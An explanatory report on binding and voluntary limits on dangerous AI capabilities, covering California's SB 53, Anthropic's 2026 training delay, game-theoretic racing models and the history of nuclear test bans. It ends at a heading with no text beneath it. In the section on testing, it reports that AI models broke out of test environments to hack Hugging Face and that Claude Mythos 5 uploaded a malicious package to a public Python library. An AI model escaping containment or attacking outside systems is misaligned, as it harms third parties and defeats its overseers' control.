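# Binding and Voluntary Limits on Testing and Deploying Dangerous AI Capabilities

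## What is a limit on a dangerous AI capability, and what makes it binding?

A dangerous AI capability is something an AI system can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a serious cyberattack or acting outside human control. Governments and AI companies limit such capabilities with rules that forbid, delay or set conditions on training, testing or deploying a system. Some limits are binding, meaning that a court, a regulator or another party to a treaty can enforce them or formally hold violators responsible. Others are voluntary, and the company or state that adopted them can drop them without a legal penalty.

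Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, came under a binding limit and set itself a voluntary one in 2026. In June, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from two models already in use, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer but disputed the government's reasons (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). In November, it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described as proactive and open to extension (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). Anthropic alone decides when its own delay ends, whereas the order could end only if the government lifted it or a court struck it down.

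### Where a limit can act

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build one. They collect and filter data, then train the model on it for weeks or months using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the base model, alternating between further training and tests until they are satisfied with the results. They then combine it with other software, such as a chat interface and filters against harmful requests, and deploy the resulting system. After deployment, they monitor and update the system, though in practice all these stages overlap.

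A limit can act at any point in this sequence, and what it can achieve depends on where it acts. At the data stage, a developer can remove text that contains dangerous knowledge. Delaying pre-training keeps the model from existing, so nobody can steal its weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the model). But the decision to delay has to rest on a forecast, since nobody can yet measure what the model will be able to do. Once post-training is under way, evaluators can measure the model's capabilities, and a rule can require stronger safeguards before anyone uses the model further.

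Lawmakers began regulating the release of AI models early. China's Interim Measures of 2023 require providers of public-facing generative AI that can influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The paper adds that Chinese rules still aim mostly at content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes. A limit imposed after release can cut off access to a model that runs on the developer's own computers, as the June order did, but it can do little about a model whose weights the public has already downloaded.

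Internal deployment, the developer's use of a model in its own work, comes between evaluation and release. Companies use their most advanced models this way for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). The work can include writing research code, generating training data and evaluating other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) singles out these tasks because they shape the developer's later systems. Outsiders can observe a release but get no comparable signal of internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that laws either leave out internal use or exempt research and development without clearly separating research from everyday internal use.

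Coverage is uneven under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on frontier AI. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which excludes internal use. Separate clauses partly cover internal use by requiring large developers to manage the catastrophic risks it poses and to send a state office a summary of their assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

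Amodei has proposed a stricter rule at this stage, legislation that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build its successor, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build ever more capable AI models. A limit on release would not cover this process, because all of it can happen inside the company.

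### Capability thresholds and compute thresholds

Most limits need a condition that triggers them, because few people want the same rules for a small translation program and a system that can plan a cyberattack.

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous capability at which the developer must add safeguards or halt. Developers usually set these thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy on what they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. Zhang and colleagues describe these frameworks as pre-commitments, in which the developer decides how to respond before it knows the result. For example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a model framework in July 2025. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings that call for more protection and oversight. Its "red lines" mark unacceptable risk and can stop further development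 or release. One red line in biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", and the framework names standard question sets for checking whether a model is near it.

A compute threshold is instead based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that total, and 20,000 such chips running continuously would take about 58 days. Later training also counts, so a developer that uses 7 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and another 4 × 10^25 on post-training has exceeded the threshold.

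Compute is an attractive measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins. But it measures effort, which is becoming a poorer guide to danger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer while in use. SB 53 does not count compute used while a model is in use. Developers can also cheaply give a small model much of a large model's ability by training it on the large model's outputs, a technique called distillation.

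Capability thresholds are tied directly to the danger, but they depend on the quality of the tests, and the same assessment finds that evaluations do not reliably show how a system will perform in real settings. Several developers have already added safeguards to new models without proof that the models had crossed a threshold, because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

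California's SB 53 combines compute and capability thresholds. Compute determines which models the law covers, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers define their own capability thresholds, since the law does not specify what level of capability is too dangerous.

### Degrees of bindingness

The usual differences between the main forms of limit are these, though an individual law or agreement can depart from them.

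| Form of limit | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company | Nobody outside it, unless a law obliges the company to follow its own policy | Criticism, lost staff or customers |
| Public pledge | Each signatory, for itself | Nobody; other signatories and the public can object | Reputation |
| Contract | The parties, together | Either party, in court | Damages or loss of the contract |
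| Executive order or directive | The government that issued it, or its successor | Government agencies | Depends on the law behind it; can include fines or prison |
| Statute | The legislature | The regulator, prosecutor or court that the statute names | The penalties in the statute |
| Treaty | The parties, together; a state can often leave after giving notice | The other parties, rarely a court | Protest, sanctions, or the end of the others' restraint |

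Anthropic's delay belongs in the top row. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the new one, so nobody outside can check that a delay took place. The objection is fair, but it does not show that the delay wasn't real. The commentary accepts that the schedule probably did change, because Anthropic had also disclosed a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

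One argument for voluntary limits is that a company can adopt them quickly, without waiting for a legislature. Another is that rivals may imitate them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that rivals copy a company's safety practices when those practices attract job candidates and customers, though he concedes that competition also pushes companies away from such practices.

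Pledges are public but usually not enforced. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, promised to assess the safety of their models before release. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber skills but did not publish the evaluations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it kept its promise.

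The June order shows that the executive branch can act much faster than a legislature, and with little explanation. According to Anthropic, the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., took effect that day and gave no specific details of the security concern. The company said governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Executive power also has limits, since a US president generally needs an act of Congress, not just an executive order, to override state AI laws.

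A statute is harder to undo, but it may let the company it binds decide much of its content. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, which turns a company policy into a legal duty. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and each violation can cost a developer up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category. The developer may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Supporters can point out that this lets the rules keep up with the technology and makes every material weakening public. It also lets a developer avoid a breach by lowering a standard before it would fail to meet it. According to AGORA's copy, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

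The line between voluntary and binding limits is just as unclear elsewhere. Developers can choose whether to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but those that decline must show in some other way that they meet the binding duties behind it. Britain set up a public institute to monitor AI risks in 2023 but still had no law on frontier development when Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) wrote *From Turing to Tomorrow*.

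Treaty limits on frontier AI are still only proposals. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the United States should pause AI research and development and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He reasons that making advanced AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so no country can gain enough time by acting alone. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

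### Two meanings of "testing"

Arms control and AI policy use the word "testing" in nearly opposite ways. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, because there the test itself is the dangerous act. Most AI rules on testing require a developer to examine its model for dangerous capabilities, so a developer breaks them by failing to test. A state that cheats on a test ban has to hide an explosion, but a developer can run an evaluation and still defeat its purpose by choosing easy questions or making little effort to draw out what the model can do.

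The contrast has weakened because an AI test can now cause damage itself. A realistic cyber evaluation gives a model tools and a target, and if the barrier around the exercise fails, the model may attack real computers. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that AI models broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Developers suspended some evaluations in 2026 as a result. Suspending tests avoids this danger, but it also stops developers from learning whether their models have reached a capability threshold.

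Existing law covers such accidents poorly. As written, SB 53 seems to require developers to report a model's break-in at an outside company only if someone is hurt, if the harm comes from a risk on a catastrophic scale (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage), or if the model deceived its developer in a way that points to greater catastrophic risk. A test that goes wrong and compromises only a few servers might not meet any of these conditions.

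### Five responses to a limit

A party that faces a limit can respond in five ways, and may move from one to another over time.

- Compliance: the party does what the limit requires, whether or not it agrees. Anthropic obeyed the June order while publicly disputing it.
- Open resistance: the party contests the limit in public, for instance in court or by political pressure. The White House did this with its executive order of December 2025 against state AI laws.
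- Reinterpretation: the party changes what it takes the limit to allow, while the text stays the same. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that permitted development and testing of space-based defences.
- Formal weakening: the party changes the text itself so that it demands less. In April 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, added a clause to its safety framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.
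- Withdrawal: the party leaves the limit altogether. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after giving the six months' notice that the treaty required.

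## Why would a party that wants a limit still evade it?

A party can sincerely favour a limit and still break it, because its best choice depends on what its rivals do. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to hold back a dangerous capability or race to build it. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are invented, but their order matches a common view of the AI race, in which each developer's best outcome is to race alone and its worst is to hold back alone.

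| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B holds back, developer A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing gets A one more point either way, and B faces the same choice. So both race and get 1 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Even if the two developers signed an agreement to hold back and meant it, each would still gain by breaking it.

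### Repetition and delay

Developers face this choice repeatedly because they train one model after another, so each can respond to a breach by racing from then on. Xinyuan Dai notes that this repeated game has been the main influence on research into international institutions since the mid-1980s.

Let d be the weight a developer puts on the next period compared with the present one. At d = 0.9, a payoff of 1 next period is worth 0.9 today. Suppose each developer holds back until it discovers that the other has raced, then races for good, and that discovery takes n periods. A developer that defects gets 4 for n periods and 1 in every period after that. One that keeps to the agreement gets 3 in every period. Keeping to it is at least as good when

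3/(1 − d) ≥ 4(1 − d^n)/(1 − d) + d^n/(1 − d)

which simplifies to

d^n ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3.

If a breach is discovered after one period, developers will cooperate as long as their discount factor d is at least 0.33, so even fairly impatient developers will comply. The minimum d rises to 0.69 if discovery takes three periods and to 0.91 if it takes twelve.

The weight d depends on more than patience, because it also falls if the competition might end before the punishment arrives. Suppose the period is a month, and a developer sees a one-in-three chance each month that somebody will gain a lead nobody can close, after which retaliation is pointless. However patient the developer is, its d cannot exceed 0.67. It will keep an agreement if breaches surface within two months (0.67² is about 0.44) but not if they take three (0.67³ is about 0.30). When rivals are only months apart, a few months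 of undetected work can change who is ahead. It is realistic for a breach to go undetected that long, given how long companies use new models internally before release.

Agreements are harder to sustain when the payoff from racing alone is larger. If that payoff is 10 instead of 4, the threshold rises from 1/3 to 7/9, and with a three-month delay d must be at least 0.92. People who believe that the first developer to build very powerful AI will win everything should therefore expect agreements to be fragile, even among patient companies.

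### When trust is enough

Racing alone may be less attractive than the table suggests, because a developer might fear that a rushed system would harm it along with everyone else. If the payoff from racing alone is 2 instead of 4 and the other payoffs are unchanged, each developer prefers to hold back if its rival does (3 against 2) and to race if its rival does (1 against 0). This is an assurance game, in which the outcome depends on trust. A developer expects to do better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. At 60%, its expected payoff is 1.8 from holding back and 1.6 from racing. At 40%, the expected payoffs are 1.2 and 1.4, so it races.

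An outsider who sees two developers racing can't tell whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, and the two need different remedies. In an assurance game, it may be enough to show each side that the other is holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would exploit the other's restraint, so the agreement must also punish violations. Arms-control scholars have long worried about the assurance problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) recall earlier work on the "security dilemma", which held that states with no real conflict of interest might still arm because each feared the other's intentions.

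### The price of a breach

Where somebody can impose a penalty, evasion pays when

gain from evasion > chance of detection × penalty.

Suppose a developer would earn an extra $50 million by skipping an evaluation and releasing a model a month early, and has a 20% chance of being caught. Under SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation, the expected penalty for one violation is $200,000. The penalty would have to exceed $250 million to deter this developer. Better detection alone wouldn't deter it, because it would lose only $1 million even if it were certain to be caught. A real developer would also weigh lost customers, lawsuits and departing staff, which may matter much more than the fine to a well-known company.

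To deter evasion, the penalty has to match what the violator gains, which may be very different from the harm it does to others. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, make this point about treaties, with oil tankers as an example. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but actual discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. Governments then required separate ballast tanks instead, and ports could turn away or detain ships that lacked the right certificate. A day's detention cost an operator about $20,000, far more than the usual fine, and compliance became almost perfect. The new rule was also easier to check, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty and how much from better detection. Rechtschaffen (2000) reviewed the evidence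 from environmental law and likewise concluded that deterrence works and that compliance suffers without meaningful sanctions, though he also wanted regulators to give companies more help in complying.

### How racing wears down safety

A developer can race a little, by cutting a week of testing or shipping with a weaker filter, and wait to see whether its rivals do the same. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this gradual erosion. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e (enmity) is how much a team minds losing.

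Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to the team, so its expected gain is εse/µ. Its expected loss is ε/n, from the added risk of disaster in cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain and loss are equal, at a safety level of s = µ/(en). If that figure is above 1, they keep full safety.

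If every team knows every capability, the leader looks only at the runner-up. It keeps a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, again up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, it settles for safety of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. Setting µ = 1 in the formulas gives these overall chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
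|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Teams in this model cut safety because each would rather risk a disaster than lose, though none wants a disaster or is careless about one. The same reasoning is behind escape clauses that let a developer relax its rules when a competitor does.

The two models differ on the effect of information because they concern different kinds of knowledge. In the repeated game, quickly discovering whether a rival is keeping its promise supports restraint, but in the other model, knowing that the rival is close behind can hurt. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy about capabilities can get in the way of building trust.

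The model is not based on data. It assumes a single race with one winner and no later rounds in which to punish anyone, which is close to a worst case for cooperation. It is good evidence that safety can erode without bad intentions, but we can't infer much from it about how fast this happens in real companies, which also have customers, regulators and future products to think about.

### Inspections that reveal too much

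An inspector who can check whether a rival is keeping its promise will often learn other things. Coe and Vaynman think this is the main reason arms control is so rare. In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other monitors it. Inspections have to reveal enough that the first state expects to be caught if it cheats, but not so much that the second state would do better to use what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces. If deterring cheating requires more access than is safe to give, no deal is possible, even though both sides would prefer one. If inspections could reveal compliance and nothing else, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat.

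A party that refuses inspection may be hiding a violation or something else it has good reason to protect. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Most of the obstruction took place at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites of the security office that both concealed the weapons programmes and protected him. He had reason to fear for his safety, because the United States was trying to have him overthrown and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials read the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

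The United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed on inspections for the 1987 treaty that eliminated their intermediate-range missiles. In the early 1980s the United States had proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept such inspections at their own sites either. Negotiators later found a narrower method, using a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the details of permitted ones.

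Coe and Vaynman also use the theory to explain why the great powers limited large warships between the world wars but not aircraft or armies. Spies could see a battleship under construction, so no inspectors were needed. But a factory that made commercial aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, and Britain feared that inspections would show how weak its defences had become. Downs and colleagues judge the naval treaties much less favourably. Two American aircraft carriers displaced about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%, and the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. The two readings can be partly reconciled, because spies could count ships much more reliably than they could estimate tonnage. How easy a treaty is to monitor therefore depends on exactly what it limits.

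The theory also assumes that detection leads to a response, but American politics discouraged a response even to the Japanese violations that officials knew of or suspected. The arms races in the cases studied make up almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but fear of inspection did not necessarily cause all of that 40%.

Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons, since ships are large and look nothing like civilian goods. Their reasoning is discouraging for limits on AI, because a commercial AI model may also be able to write attack code, and giving a verifier enough access to check a developer's training could expose the developer's trade secrets. A third party could in principle look at everything and report only whether the developer complied, but both sides would have to trust it.

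### What does good compliance prove?

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that states mostly keep their treaties because officials don't have time to reconsider every commitment, governments negotiate treaties to fit their interests, and people feel bound by rules they have accepted. When a state does fall short, the paper argues, the calculated evasion described so far is less often the cause than vague wording, a lack of money or administrative ability, or the time it takes to change an economy. A government can sign a treaty on air pollution in good faith and still fail to control its own power stations and drivers.

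A party can also use vague wording to test how far it can go. The 1972 treaty on missile defence required certain radars to be on the edge of a country's territory. The Soviet Union put some about 400 kilometres inside its border, and the United States did not react. It then began another at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Chayes and Chayes treat this as the only alleged Soviet violation that could not reasonably be disputed. The United States also tested the limits, covering missile silos during construction work despite a promise not to use deliberate concealment.

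Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can measure how often states comply overall. One would have to decide, for instance, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Their working assumption is that states generally tend to comply, which they adopt because it draws attention to practical ways of improving treaties.

Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally high but think it proves much less than it seems to, because states choose which treaties to sign and avoid the ones they expect to break. The important measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. In their worked example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation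 can't sustain a cut deeper than about 37%.

Much of the record fits the view that agreements need stronger enforcement when they require more than the parties would have done anyway. The second US–Soviet treaty on strategic arms let each side's total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%, in line with what both had planned. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. As trade rules became more demanding, governments gave the World Trade Organization stronger means of enforcement than its predecessor had.

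The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War are difficult cases for this theory because they made deep cuts with no real provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the treaties may have been shallower than they look, since the Soviet system that would have built the weapons was disappearing. This may be true, but if a deep treaty that holds can always be reclassified as a shallow one, no evidence could count against the theory. Downs and colleagues also admit that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined, though governments know much less about how to bring them about.

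The warning about depth seems right for AI. A developer that promises to run tests it already runs will have a perfect record, but that record is no evidence of how it would behave under a limit that required a sacrifice. The warning about ambiguity applies too, because a missed deadline or an incomplete report isn't proof of bad faith. The pattern of breaches should help distinguish honest failure from deliberate evasion. Breaches caused by confusion or incapacity should cluster around vague clauses and inexperienced companies, and become rarer once a regulator clarifies the rule or offers help. Breaches caused by temptation should cluster among capable developers with a rival close behind, and continue until the penalties rise.

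### Opposing a limit without evading it

Some parties resist a limit because they believed from the start that it would do more harm than good. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank, argues that the US government is so anxious to protect the arms control process that it rarely acts on violations, and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. In the game above, its position is that of the developer that holds back and gets 0 while its rival gets 4. A government that expects that outcome should refuse the agreement and take the payoff of 1 from open competition. It may want mutual restraint as much as anyone, but doesn't believe that the limit will produce it.

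Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing international order and its rivals want to overturn it. This contradicts Coe and Vaynman, who argue that a rival's aims stop mattering once monitoring is good enough to catch cheating and the other side responds to it. The 1987 missile treaty suggests that "impossible" is too strong, but Trachtenberg's conclusion may hold in practice wherever adequate inspections would be too dangerous to accept. Governments also have to want a deal before they can negotiate inspections, and Weisiger (2024) examines why adversaries choose to negotiate at all in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*.

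The other reason is a suspicion that the limit protects incumbents, the companies or states already in the lead. A rule can do this by imposing a fixed cost that large companies can easily afford. A $20 million evaluation is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company earning $20 billion, but 40% for one earning $50 million. A rule can also protect incumbents by forbidding others from acquiring what they already have.

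The history of arms control partly supports the suspicion. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. But he adds that both feared such challenges would make war between them more likely, so protecting their position also helped prevent war. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) similarly finds that policymakers have usually sought advantage, stability and disarmament at once, citing the American negotiation of the 1972 missile-defence treaty as an example.

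A limit can be worthwhile even if its backer is self-interested, so it is more useful to ask how much the backer would give up compared with everyone else. There is less reason for suspicion when a law puts its heaviest duties on the largest companies, as SB 53 does, and more when the backer has already finished the work it wants to forbid. For example, a state that has completed its main series of nuclear tests gives up much less under a test ban than one that is still designing its first warhead.

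## What happened when states limited nuclear tests?

The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 2,056 nuclear tests since 1945. Governments have agreed four times to limit testing. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing from November 1958 to September 1961 without signing a treaty. In 1963 the same three countries banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to keep their underground tests to 150 kilotons or less (a kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). A treaty against all nuclear explosions opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force.

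The table covers the tests of all countries from 1951, when regular testing began.

| Years | Main limit | In the air or under water | Underground | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–58 | None until November 1958 | 269 | 22 | 36 |
| 1959–60 | US, Soviet and British moratorium | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1961–63 | Moratorium collapses; partial ban from October 1963 | 180 | 119 | 100 |
| 1964–75 | Partial ban | 61 | 664 | 60 |
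| 1976–90 | Partial ban and 150-kiloton limit | 8 | 678 | 46 |
| 1991–96 | National moratoria | 0 | 35 | 6 |
| 1997–September 2026 | Comprehensive ban, not in force | 0 | 10 | 0.3 |

### A pause without a treaty

The moratorium worked while it lasted: the three countries that observed it conducted no tests in 1959 or 1960, and the three explosions in 1960 were all French. But the number of explosions had more than doubled just beforehand, from 55 in 1957 to 116 in 1958, apparently because governments were hurrying to finish their work before the pause.

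The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and held 58 atmospheric tests before the end of the year. Nobody can organise that many tests in four months from scratch, so Soviet engineers had presumably been preparing while their government still kept to the moratorium. Those preparations did not break the moratorium, and seismometers could not detect them. The United States saw the breach at once but held only 10 tests that year, all underground, and did not catch up until 1962, when it held 96. In the repeated game, the important delay is the time until a rival discovers the breach. Here the United States discovered it immediately but responded slowly, which gave the Soviet Union much the same advantage as late discovery would have.

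Countries held 178 tests in 1962, more than in any other year. From 1959 to 1962 they averaged 63 a year, fewer than in 1958 but more than in 1957. So the moratorium seems mostly to have postponed tests.

### Testing moves underground

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground tests because of a dispute over inspection. Telling a small underground explosion from an earthquake might have required a visit to the site, and the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would use such visits to spy. This is the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. Kinji Koyama, a researcher at a Japanese disarmament centre, explains that negotiators avoided this problem by limiting the ban to places where tests could be detected without on-site inspection.

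The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain never tested in the atmosphere after signing the 1963 treaty. France and China, which had not signed, carried out 69 atmospheric tests between them after 1963, with France stopping in 1974 and China in 1980. The treaty also spared many people from radioactive fallout. It did not stop the arms race, because the signatories went on testing underground. A Soviet participant in the later threshold test ban talks recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that underground testing continued "intensively". About 70% of all nuclear tests took place after 1963.

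The ban disrupted Soviet testing much more than American testing. The United States had already conducted 100 of its 143 tests in 1962 and 1963 underground. The Soviet Union had held only two underground tests by then, compared with 219 in the air, and its total dropped from 79 tests in 1962 to 9 in 1964. It didn't match the American rate until the 1970s. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the treaty was shallow for the United States and fairly deep for the Soviet Union, at least for a few years.

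### Did the Soviet Union exceed 150 kilotons?

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited the explosive yield of underground tests but not their number. The United States and the Soviet Union began to observe the limit in 1976. Between 1968–1975 and 1977–1984, American tests fell from 260 to 138, while Soviet tests rose from 156 to 202. Judging whether the limit restrained either country therefore required knowing the yields of its tests, and the United States had to estimate Soviet yields from thousands of kilometres away.

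The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, sets out the method. An underground explosion sends out P waves, fast waves that travel deep through the Earth. Analysts at a distant station measure the height of the wave, A, in nanometres and the length of one cycle, T, in seconds. The magnitude is

m = log10(A/T) + B

where B corrects for distance. A test one magnitude higher than another thus produces waves ten times as high. Analysts then look at explosions whose yields they already know and work out what magnitude goes with each yield. American analysts knew the yields of their own tests and of some French ones, but of very few Soviet ones.

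The trouble is that the same explosion produces different waves in different places. The rock deep under Nevada, where the United States tested, is hot and perhaps partly molten, and it absorbs much of the energy. The rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is old, cold and solid, and lets the waves through. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, quote the standard relations for the two sites, with the yield Y in kilotons:

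Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log10 Y

Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log10 Y

A 150-kiloton Soviet test has a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176, or 6.08. An analyst who puts 6.08 into the Nevada relation gets

log10 Y = (6.08 − 3.92)/0.81 = 2.67

which is a yield of about 470 kilotons. A perfectly legal test then looks like a violation by a factor of three. A real 150-kiloton test in Nevada would have had a magnitude of only 5.68.

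The US government knew about this effect and subtracted a correction from Soviet magnitudes before estimating yields, but experts disagreed about how much to subtract. Under the relations above, subtracting 0.2 from the same test's magnitude gives a yield of about 260 kilotons, subtracting 0.35 gives about 170, and subtracting 0.4 gives 150. Two experts whose corrections differed by 0.2 could therefore disagree about whether the Soviet Union was complying with the treaty.

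Critics suspected that the correction was politically motivated. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, criticized the Carter administration for adopting assumptions in 1977 that lowered its estimates of Soviet yields instead of challenging Moscow. Some tests had previously appeared to be 300 kilotons. The think tank also pointed out that analysts can compare explosions at a single site very accurately, and that most of the suspicious ones were in one area, Shagan River. In 1987, the Reagan administration concluded that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty.

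Strong physical evidence of several kinds supported the correction, although it is reasonable to be suspicious when a government that wants a treaty revises its figures in the other side's favour. Measurements of heat flow and electrical conductivity also pointed to hot rock under the western United States. Surface waves mostly avoid this hot zone, so researchers could compare them with P waves for each explosion. For surface waves of equal strength, the P waves from Nevada were weaker than those from the Soviet site by 0.3 to 0.4 of a magnitude. Government panels of seismologists repeatedly recommended a larger correction over the following decade, so the change did not depend on one administration. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, concluded that neglecting these differences had produced false claims of cheating. Comparing tests at one site removes the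 effect of geology but shows only which explosion was larger. Without an explosion of known yield at that site, nobody can tell whether the largest was 150 kilotons or 300.

An episode from 1960 supports the geologists. The Soviet Union had set off 660 tons of chemical explosive underground in Kyrgyzstan and told Western negotiators that the blast was seismically equivalent to a 5-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. Albert Latter, an American physicist, replied that he did not accept the claim because it came without confirming details. Khalturin and colleagues find the Soviet statement understandable in hindsight. If the Semipalatinsk relation also applied at the Kyrgyz site, the explosion would have produced a seismic signal like that of a Nevada test of about 3 kilotons, which is closer to the Soviet figure than to the actual 0.66 kilotons.

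Even with the right correction, individual estimates of a test's size vary. The US government described its estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 times out of 100 a 150-kiloton test would give a reading between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above 150 kilotons. The same methods gave best estimates above 150 kilotons for about as many American tests. A country that tests right at the limit should expect half its readings to be above it. Independent estimates put the seven largest Soviet explosions from 1976 to 1982 very close together at around 150 kilotons, which suggests that the Soviet Union was testing up to the treaty's limit.

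The scatter also leaves less room for cheating than it seems to. If the Soviet Union had held ten tests at 200 kilotons, the random errors would largely have cancelled out, and the average would have been accurate to within a factor of about 1.25. American analysts would have seen an average between 160 and 250 kilotons, which is over the limit. Much of the dispute was about geology because a wrong correction for it pushes every reading in the same direction, so averaging does not remove the error.

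### Settling the dispute by measuring together

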